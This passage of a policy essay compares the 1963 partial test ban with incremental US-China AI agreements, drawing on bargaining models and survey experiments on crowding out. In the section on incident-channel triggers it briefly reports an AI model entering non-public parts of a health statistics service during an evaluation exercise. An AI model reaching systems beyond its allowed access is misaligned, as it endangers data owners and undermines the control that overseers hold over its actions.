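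The argument over inspections between 1960 and 1963 looked a little like this. Kennedy and Khrushchev each moved by small amounts and then waited for the other to respond. But there was no arbitrator to raise or lower the number of inspections when Kennedy reduced his demand, and Khrushchev withdrew his offers when it suited him. The main danger of an unanswered concession was that opponents at home could attack the leader who made it.

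Compte and Jehiel have another version that is closer to a partial treaty, in which several parties contribute to a project and any of them can stop and carry out a smaller project with the contributions made so far. A partial agreement here is both a product of the parties' earlier concessions and a point at which they can stop. The more the parties value the smaller project, the less they lose by abandoning the large one.

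In a later model by Dutta (2023), backing down from a demand is costly. Bargainers who know each other well agree at once, and gradual demands appear only when agreement is delayed. If experience with a first treaty makes rivals more familiar with each other, the model gives some support to the stepping-stone reading. But it is hard to say whether eleven days of talks in Moscow made the superpowers familiar in Dutta's sense.

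### Starting with fewer states

An agreement can also be partial because only some states join it. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) explains why founders might prefer to admit members in stages, starting with the states that want the most cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call this sequential construction. Its effect depends on the rules about who decides and when.

In a simple example, five states prefer limits on some activity with strictness 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The founders of the agreement adopt the middle preference among themselves, and later changes need four of five votes. If all five states are founders, they set the limit at 6. If only the three strictest are founders, they set it at 8. Once the other two join, three of the five members would prefer a looser limit, but they are one vote short of changing it.

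The late joiners must prefer membership at 8 to staying out, perhaps because members trade with each other on better terms. Meeting this condition is the main difficulty in arms control, because the states that most need limiting are often the least willing to join. A test ban among three committed states, for example, would not have been useful without the Soviet Union.

The 1963 treaty took nearly the opposite course. The main rivals were members from the start and over a hundred states eventually joined, but the treaty set only the limits that the most reluctant of its three original parties would accept. Each of the three could also veto amendments, so one reluctant founder could keep the ban partial forever. In the example, four votes were enough to change the limit, and no single state could prevent it. The landmine ban fits sequential construction better, though Russia and China have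 not joined.

### From trade and climate to arms

These models leave out much of what mattered in 1963. In Levy's model and in Battaglini and Harstad's, a median voter decides, but American treaties need two-thirds of the Senate, so the deciding senator is more sceptical than the median senator. A comprehensive ban was therefore harder to ratify than it would have been under a simple majority vote. Soviet leaders faced no competitive elections. Voters' satisfaction with a partial deal could make an American president less eager for a full one, but we can infer little from it about what Khrushchev or Brezhnev would accept.

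In the models of Beccherle and Tirole and of Battaglini and Harstad, governments can also pay each other. If a deal produces a net gain for the two sides combined, the winner can compensate the loser. The United States could hardly have paid the Soviet Union to accept a test ban that favoured American weapons, and concessions on other subjects, such as Germany, were a clumsy substitute. Without such payments, rivals may have to settle for a partial agreement because it is the only one that leaves both better off.

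The climate model may be wrong about how a rival would react to an arms buildup. A region that pollutes more can lead others to pollute less because the damage is shared, but a country that builds more missiles usually provokes its rival into building more too. That response weakens the incentive to arm as a bargaining tactic. If one side tries the tactic anyway, both may enter the next negotiation with larger arsenals. The brinkmanship effect still applies to arms because missiles, like pollution, make the other side worse off if talks fail.

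Trust and monitoring probably matter more in arms control than in trade, because a country may fear for its survival if a nuclear rival cheats but loses only some income if a trading partner does. If a partial agreement reduces that fear, it could make a full one easier to reach, by more than anything in Levy's model allows. Battaglini and Harstad note that arms control and trade treaties tend to have stronger enforcement than environmental ones, so their results about weak treaties may apply less to arms control.

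In a 1998 model of arms control by the political scientist James Fearon, states first hold out for better terms and then enforce the deal over many rounds. Fearon found that states that care more about the future can enforce an agreement more easily but also bargain harder over it, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. For that reason, the five-year freeze on missile launchers in 1972 may have been easier to accept than a permanent one.

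None of these models includes a protest movement that is slow to rebuild after its members stop protesting. Losing the movement's pressure for a few years would do little harm if it returned as soon as a full ban became feasible, but the American movement took about fifteen years to recover.

The models also leave out institutions that a partial agreement strengthens. Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the weapons laboratories more to lose from a comprehensive ban. In the notation of the example, D can be negative. If the promises made a comprehensive ban 1 point harder to reach and the trust gained in 1963 made it 3 points easier, D would be only 2, and a treaty that removed 7 points of pressure would still have made a comprehensive ban less likely.

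## What experiments show about small measures and public support

The median voter in Levy's model turns down a wider deal because a smaller one has already delivered most of its benefits. Researchers have tested whether real people do something similar by telling a randomly chosen group of participants about a small measure and then asking all participants about a larger one. Because the group is chosen at random, the other participants show how people would have responded without the small measure, a comparison the history of 1963 can't provide. But nearly all of these experiments concern climate policy or everyday good deeds, and none of those described below covered arms control or AI.

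### A green default and a carbon tax

In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on "nudges", mild measures that steer people without bans or charges. Their nudge would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The larger measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

In the first experiment, Americans recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax, and 70 per cent accepted it. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 per cent chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

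The table also includes the later results. Its last three rows compare people who decided on the tax first with people who decided on the nudge first. Everyone in these rows decided on both measures.

| Version | People | Tax support without the nudge, or before it (%) | Tax support with the nudge, or after it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70 | 55 |
| Repeat with the same wording | 401 | 72 | 63 |
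| Repeat stressing what the tax would cost people | 399 | 46 | 38 |
| Cost stressed, new sample | 402 | 45 | 26 |
| Cost stressed, nudge about pensions instead | 400 | 44 | 44 |
| Order of decisions varied | 409 | 61 | 43 |
| Order varied, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76 | 59 |
| Order varied, online sample again | 379 | 70 | 60 |

Three of the seven gaps for the green nudge are small enough that chance could explain them individually, but the seven combined give an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points when support is near half. The pension row suggests that people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. The effect ran in only one direction, since deciding on the tax first did not lower support for the nudge.

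In the last experiment, the researchers told some people, before they decided on anything, that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions. Support for the tax was 72 per cent in this group, compared with 60 per cent among people who had decided on the nudge without this information. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes had a similar effect, with support at 73 per cent. Support for the nudge itself was 79 per cent among people who learned how little it would achieve, compared with 82 per cent among those who did not.

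### Reminders of energy saving in Japan

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Roughly four years after the campaign, Seth Werfel, then a Stanford graduate student, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan to test whether personal effort reduces support for government action. Half read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The rest read the description without a checklist or read nothing about the campaign, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

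Stanford News (2017) reported that people who completed the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with one very easy step had no effect. But people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15 per cent less likely to support the tax, and this effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment.

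Both halves of the sample had lived through the same campaign, so Werfel measured how being reminded of their efforts affected people's opinions, not how the efforts themselves did.

*Crowding out*, a paper from the New Zealand institute Landcare Research, found a similar effect in a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture.

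### When companies act first

A partial treaty is a restraint governments place on themselves, so a closer parallel is a company that restrains itself before the law requires it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how such restraint affects support for regulation among American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants whether they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary step by the industry and asked again. The step was either shallow (30 per cent recycled content) or deep (70 per cent), and either half or all of the companies took part.

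Fairly modest voluntary steps made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The share of companies taking part mattered more than how much each one did. In simulations based on the answers, supporters of regulation won 68 per cent of the time if companies did nothing, 16 per cent if all companies took a shallow step and 4 per cent if all took a deep one, according to a summary by Malhotra (2019).

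The Limited Test Ban Treaty was broad and shallow, since over a hundred states eventually joined but the main parties could keep testing underground. If people judge treaties as they judge industries, the long list of signatories may have reassured them more than the treaty's terms justified. The analogy is loose, however, because France and China stayed out and their atmospheric tests made news for years.

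This result does not always hold. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes two studies in which announcements of new corporate practices could raise support for a law requiring those practices, depending on people's politics. This may be because the announcements alert people to a problem they had not thought the law should deal with.

### When a small yes leads to a larger one

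The best-known experimental support for the stepping-stone view is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In one experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

The effect is real but modest. In a meta-analysis, Beaman and colleagues (1983) found a small average effect, with many studies showing no effect or the reverse. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17 between the small request and later agreement, even under the best conditions. If about half of all people agree to the larger request, that means roughly 58 per cent agree after a small request and 42 per cent agree without one. The topic had to be a good cause, and the length of the delay between the requests made no difference.

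Dillard and his co-authors found an effect almost as large (0.15) for the opposite tactic, in which someone opens with a large request, gets a refusal and quickly asks for less. Campaigners might take this as a reason to demand a full ban even when they expect a partial one.

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough recent review, combined 217 results from 31,242 people who had first done, recalled or imagined something good. A good deed reliably led to more good deeds only in foot-in-the-door studies, where the effect was 0.44 standard deviations.

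These experiments are hard to apply to treaties. In them, the same person answers both requests, but most citizens in 1963 had not agreed to anything. Governments, senators and campaigners who lobbied for ratification had. Agreeing once might have made it easier for them to agree again, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their first agreement only on conditions that made a second harder.

### Studies that found no loss of support

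Recent research on climate policy suggests that the safety-valve effect is less general than it seemed. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, reported in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*. In the first, 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students rated ten climate measures. Some saw mostly lifestyle changes, some mostly government policies, and some an even mix. In the second, about 625 Australians from the general population rated only lifestyle changes, rated only government policies, or took a science quiz instead.

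What people had rated did not significantly affect their support for government policies, their belief that society needed major change or how much responsibility they assigned to the government. In each sample, it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in any of these answers.

This is good evidence against a large effect of merely hearing about small measures, but it does not overturn the experiments on the green default. The first experiment had only about a hundred people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as 0.30 standard deviations, though the second was less likely to miss one. More importantly, Ghasemi and colleagues' participants rated small measures but could not adopt one. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein let people put the small measure into effect, though only hypothetically, which is closer to signing a treaty.

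Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people think about. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that reflecting on one's own green behaviour rarely harmed support for climate policy. One condition for harm was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. Recalling past actions initially lowered support for a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared and even reversed when people considered how those actions fitted their values.

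If the cost condition holds generally, a comprehensive test ban should have been fairly safe from this kind of effect, because it would have cost ordinary citizens nothing. The other evidence for the condition is mixed. Making the carbon tax look cheaper restored support for it, but stressing its cost did not widen the gap between people who were offered the nudge and people who were not. Malhotra and colleagues also found a loss of support for rules that bind companies rather than households.

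Two experiments from 2025 measured willingness to take political action as well as opinions. In one with 3,895 people, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues taught Americans which personal changes reduce emissions most (*Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, 2025). Participants committed to more effective personal changes. But they became less willing to commit to collective action, such as voting on climate or joining demonstrations, according to Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires*.

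In the other experiment, *Action planning interventions to promote individual and collective climate action* (2025), 1,586 participants planned personal steps, political steps or nothing. Planning one kind of action made people readier to take other actions of the same kind, but planning personal action did not make them readier to take political action.

### Possible reasons for a loss or gain

The most direct explanation for a loss of support is that people feel enough has been done. Werfel favoured this explanation in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), because the effect was larger among people who had done more. The 2019 experiments also fit this explanation, since the loss disappeared when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. But even participants who already knew that the tax was more effective were less willing to adopt it when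 a nudge was available. Some of them may just have welcomed an excuse to avoid a cost.

Moral licensing is the related idea that a good deed relieves guilt, so people feel free to behave worse afterwards. The evidence for it has weakened. In a 2001 experiment, people who had rejected openly prejudiced statements later showed more discrimination in an imaginary hiring decision. The effect was 0.87 standard deviations, but a replication across many laboratories found only 0.15. Ferguson and colleagues found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour (0.25), not in those that measured whether people did less good. Withholding support from a treaty seems closer to doing less good. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good made people oppose government action, but the results were inconclusive.

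A small measure may also change whom people hold responsible. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with a total of 1,800 people. Those who read about measures aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely to propose similar measures and to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem. They were also more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals than to one that seeks reform. Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that people who were asked to invent policies repeated the kind they had just read about, which may be why the two sets of results differ.

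Explanations for a gain in support mostly involve commitment. People who agree to a small request may come to see themselves as helpful, or may want to appear consistent. In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) argued that several processes operate at once, including conformity to what others do and resistance to feeling pushed. Some of these make people more likely to agree to a larger request and others make them less likely, which could explain why starting with a small request sometimes fails or backfires.

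A small measure might also change what people see as normal, so that once a government has accepted one limit, further limits look ordinary. Experiments on norms offer some support for the general idea, but not that the effect lasts. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed 2,688 Americans videos that corrected their false beliefs about other people's views on climate action, explained a carbon tax, or did both. Support for the tax rose at first, but the gain faded within several months.

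These explanations suggest that presentation matters. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends describing small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Kennedy described the treaty this way in 1963 and warned of its limits, but activism declined anyway. The advice could still be right, since activists might have left faster if he hadn't followed it. Kennedy's audience also had years to forget his warning, whereas people in the 2019 experiment made their decisions minutes after reading theirs.

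### From survey answers to movements and governments

Survey experiments measure opinion within minutes of the treatment, but the safety-valve reading is about effects over years. The few studies that follow people for longer find little lasting change in either direction. *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* used four yearly surveys of 2,778 Australians from 2021 to 2024. People who did more for the climate at home also tended to support climate policy more in the same year. But a rise or fall in someone's personal efforts did not reliably predict a change in their policy support or political activity a year later. Because the study was observational, there could still be an effect that something else cancelled out.

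The experiments also leave out the removal of a visible harm, such as contaminated air or milk, which Boyer thought mattered most in 1963. Support falls in them while people are thinking about what they or others have done, and Werfel had to remind people of their energy saving to produce the effect. Testing whether a partial measure acts as a safety valve by letting people forget the larger danger would require a different study, perhaps one that follows people for years after a government removes the visible part of that danger.

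Even if the laboratory effect carried over, it would not by itself have turned the public against a comprehensive ban. A 15-point drop in the average support that Graham found for a mutual halt would leave 52 per cent, still a majority. Whether the most committed people kept working mattered more, and the experiments are more worrying on that point. Werfel's recycling question had its largest effect on people who cared most, Malhotra and colleagues found that activists relaxed their demands too, and Goldwert's participants became less willing to vote or demonstrate. These results fit the decline of the organised movement after the treaty.

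We can infer less about governments from this evidence. The officials in Malhotra and colleagues' study and the policy graduates in the 2019 experiments reacted much as ordinary people did, so expertise does not reliably prevent this reaction. But they answered alone, with no generals to satisfy or rival to negotiate with. None of these experiments tested whether keeping a first agreement makes an adversary easier to trust, which is the main way a treaty is supposed to become a stepping stone. They therefore give a rough idea of how much pressure a partial deal might remove, but almost no idea of how much easier it might make a full one to reach.

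## What AI agreements have done so far

Since November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China have reached a handful of small understandings on artificial intelligence. None of these limits how capable AI systems may become. Two concern human control over military decisions, and most of the rest commit the governments only to talk to each other and give warnings. These understandings may eventually test whether rivals trust each other more after keeping a first agreement.

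### The 2024 statement and the talks that lapsed

In November 2023 the United States and China decided to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States saw them as a specialised way to manage security risks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest.

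In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China until the new dialogue began.

The Lima statement was a very narrow partial agreement that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not restrict any other military use of AI, including software that warns of an attack or proposes targets. A president who ordered a launch because of a false computer warning would still have kept to it. The leaders set up no verification, and it is hard to see how they could have, since outsiders cannot watch a government reach such a decision. Neither side probably had to give up much, because neither had announced any plan to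 let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

Asia Society reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of who had staffed it. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that someone who spoke to Donald Trump's incoming team during the transition recommended continuing the dialogue but found little interest. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that by September 2026 the United States and China had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

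### How the talks resumed in 2026

The talks resumed because of alarm about Mythos, an AI model with powerful hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic released to a limited group of users in the spring of 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes shared alarm in Washington and Beijing, and quiet discussions before Trump's visit to China that May about an emergency channel.

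Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, also see signs that the two governments had begun to worry about similar risks. The Trump administration issued an executive order to strengthen its oversight of the most advanced models. Xi had called for better warning and emergency response systems and had recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

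Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). They discussed AI guardrails and sales of American chips, but The Next Web reported that the signed text many observers were waiting for did not appear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks.

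Senior officials took about four months to meet. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted the analyst Paul Triolo, who did not expect a first meeting to solve any major problems but thought officials would try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier AI model is. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI on 20 September as part of their trade talks in New York. The passages on AI that the governments published later that week did not define a frontier model or include a protocol on non-state actors.

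### The AI dialogue and the AI incident channel

After Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of the results. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (the AI incident channel), a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents.

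The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has nearly the same wording but refers to AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, a term Trump prefers. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. Neither difference matters much, but they suggest that officials had not settled every word.

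Each government described the AI safety channel in a single sentence, while the 1963 memorandum on the Washington-Moscow hotline was far more detailed. The Chinese text also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

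The published passages on AI contain no promise to seek deeper limits, whereas the Limited Test Ban Treaty named a comprehensive ban as its parties' goal. American officials have been openly wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

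Chinese officials, unlike American ones, want the dialogue to lead to international rules. Asked by a reporter whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

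### Staffing, triggers and meetings

Bessent gave the fullest public explanation of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". This is the closest an American official came to calling the dialogue a first step, though Bessent did not mention limits.

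China had not publicly listed the same topics. Its summary covered risks and benefits only in general terms, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, neither government had disclosed who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or how the other side should respond to one.

The trigger is likely to be the hardest of these to settle. Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, but each government would still have to decide which incidents qualify. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Nothing published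 so far specifies whether an American official should warn China about an event like this. Warnings about every such event would soon become routine, but a serious warning might come too late if officials waited for certainty.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue has held a session. The governments promised a "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the New York talks as the first. Bessent said beforehand that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. But the official Chinese account of that meeting does not record a session of the dialogue, and the governments had not announced a separate date for one as of two days before the meeting. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

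### How earlier US-China crisis lines fared

China and the United States already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say the two countries have a poor record of using them in emergencies.

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, and in April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. Calls on the hotline went unanswered both times. The defence link went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China had not formally suspended the link on either occasion, but Karson and Koh think it made the link effectively unusable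 by cancelling several other military talks in protest at Pelosi's visit.

The defence link also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That may suit a planned conversation between ministers, but it would be useless if an AI system were attacking computer networks in both countries at once.

These cases suggest that the main weakness was political. In 1967 the Soviet premier used the Washington-Moscow hotline to influence what the United States did next. In 1999 and 2001 Chinese leaders were angry, and may have preferred to show it or to agree on a position among themselves before speaking. A new line for AI incidents would not remove either motive. It might work better for an accident that threatens both countries than for one in which each blames the other. For that reason, Karson and Koh recommend keeping hostile acts by governments off the channel.

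They chose their four examples, all failures, to argue for a new channel. They do not count the times officials used the older lines without trouble, so the examples do not show how often the lines fail. But a crisis line is mainly for emergencies like these, and four failures are enough to doubt that the AI incident channel will work merely because it exists.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

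Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump then told NBC News that both thought guardrails for AI, at least minimal ones, were a positive thing. When the interviewer asked what he meant by minimal, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters account in B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) treated this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but Trump's words support only the weaker claim that both leaders liked the idea.

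The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave two narrower versions, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

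These versions would have quite different effects. If humans must take part in every military decision that AI makes, a missile defence system could not fire on its own at an incoming missile. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, a commander could approve an offensive and then let machines choose thousands of targets. "Involved" could mean that a human decides, or only that a human watches. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

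The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and make sure AI "always remains under human control". The account is compatible with what Bessent described, but it doesn't mention military operations or minimum guardrails. Wang had used similar words in October about AI in general.

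The table lists each understanding and who has described it publicly.

| Date and place | Understanding | Described by | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | What counts as control |
| May 2026, Beijing | A government dialogue on AI | Both governments | Agenda and members |
| September 2026, Washington | The AI incident channel | Both governments | Staff, triggers and responses |
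| November 2026, Shenzhen | Minimum guardrails are a good thing | Trump | What the minimum is |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent | "Involvement" and "major" |

The Lima statement is still the only limit on the use of AI that both governments have publicly described in the same terms. If Chinese officials confirm Bessent's version, the Shenzhen understanding would be broader because it would also cover conventional weapons.

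### Chips and regulation in the same weeks

Competition over AI continued throughout these talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best AI chip that China could buy under licence. He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

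Trump consistently opposed strict rules. In September, when he agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he said he opposed strong regulation to control the technology and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. Kennedy had given the Senate a similarly mixed message about the test ban in August 1963.

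This does not show that the AI agreements acted as a safety valve. American chip controls and Trump's dislike of regulation both existed before September, and none of the sources suggests that the dialogue made either politically easier. To show that the agreements were a safety valve, we would need evidence that the government would have accepted stricter limits without the dialogue to offer instead.

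It is mildly encouraging that the new chip restrictions did not stop Trump and Xi from talking. In 2022 China had responded to a political quarrel by cancelling military talks. In November 2026 Xi met Trump three days after the restrictions and still called for closer coordination on AI risks, despite "fresh friction" over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Both leaders had strong reasons to meet anyway, including a trade truce due to expire in January, so AI may have had little to do with the meeting.

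### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. Experts now have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty.

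There is no sign that the decision was connected to the Shenzhen meeting, although it came two days afterward and deals with a similar question. The UN discussions began long before the US-China dialogue, and the conference would have had to decide what to do next whatever happened in Shenzhen. The American position also suggests a limit to the Shenzhen understanding, since a government can accept that humans should be involved in major military actions and still oppose a treaty that requires it.

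Unlike the US-China dialogue, the UN process has a set date for producing a text. Talks with set dates led to deeper limits in the ozone case, but those delegates were already aiming for controls. The delegates in Geneva have put off deciding whether to seek controls.

### Did the 2024 statement make the later ones easier?

The best evidence that it did is the similarity of the ideas. In 2024 the leaders accepted human control over one military decision, and in 2026 Bessent described human involvement in many more. It is easier to extend a principle that both governments have accepted than to agree on a new one, and Chinese officials could endorse it in Shenzhen without changing their position. This would resemble, on a smaller scale, how the NPT's drafters reused parts of the 1963 treaty.

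But the diplomatic record points mostly to other causes. The Geneva talks had stopped, a new American administration had shown little interest in restarting them, and the Treasury had taken over from the National Security Council and the State Department. The alarm about Mythos in the spring of 2026 fits the timing much better. Both governments could see the same new danger, as the superpowers could in 1962 with new nuclear states. Bessent's published remarks do not refer to the Lima statement as a model. On this evidence, the leaders would probably have opened the 2026 dialogue without it, though they might have taken longer to reach the Shenzhen understanding on military action.

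The steps taken in 2026 form a clearer sequence. The leaders agreed in May to hold talks, officials held them in September, and the leaders then announced the dialogue and the channel. Each meeting gave officials something to prepare for the next, and another is due in Miami in December. But so far communication has mostly led to more communication, as with the upgrade of the Washington-Moscow hotline in 1971.

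Some people involved in US-China business expect easier agreements to help with harder ones. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Michelle Ng of the Straits Times that the two sides might build trust by starting with something relatively easy. However, he was talking about farm trade, and he named AI and chip controls as the contentious subjects.

### Public pressure since September

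If the agreements were acting as a safety valve, concern about AI should have fallen after September, or campaigners should have started saying that the governments had the problem under control. Calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics had been growing for weeks before the summit, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

There has been little sign since then that public pressure over AI has eased. Polls have long shown general unease about AI among Americans. In November's midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI. Groups that want stricter safety rules and groups backed by the AI industry both spent money on the races.

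This is weak evidence against the safety-valve reading. To show a change, pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after the summit. They would also need to ask whether people had heard of the agreements, since an agreement can hardly reassure people who don't know about it. Much of the American public debate about AI concerns job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A warning line to Beijing addresses none of these, so voters who cared about them had no reason to be satisfied by it. People who worry mainly about war or a loss of control over AI are a smaller group, and general polls and election results may miss a change in their views.

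The record is also very short. Only ten weeks have passed since the Washington summit, and in November Bessent said the governments were still setting up the AI incident channel. It is not yet known whether anyone will answer it in a crisis. Ten weeks after the foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, it had been in force for less than a week. Nobody could have known then how quickly the protest movement would shrink or how long the next limit on nuclear tests would take.

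## How the two readings apply to incremental AI agreements

Proposals for what the United States and China should do next about AI range from regular talks without commitments to a verified halt in the most advanced development. Each proposal depends on a prediction about whether small agreements will lead to larger ones or take their place. These predictions match the two readings of the 1963 test ban, though few of the people making the proposals mention it.

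### Talking without signing

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts. The experts would discuss a short list of risks that both countries can treat as engineering problems: AI help with cyberattacks or with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would compare methods of testing models and reducing these risks, and the governments would not trade concessions.

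Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In their view, the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of that announcement, because each already had its own reasons to keep humans in control. Such understandings are easy to reach, but they are weak evidence that either side would keep a promise that required it to give something up, which is the main thing a first agreement would need to show.

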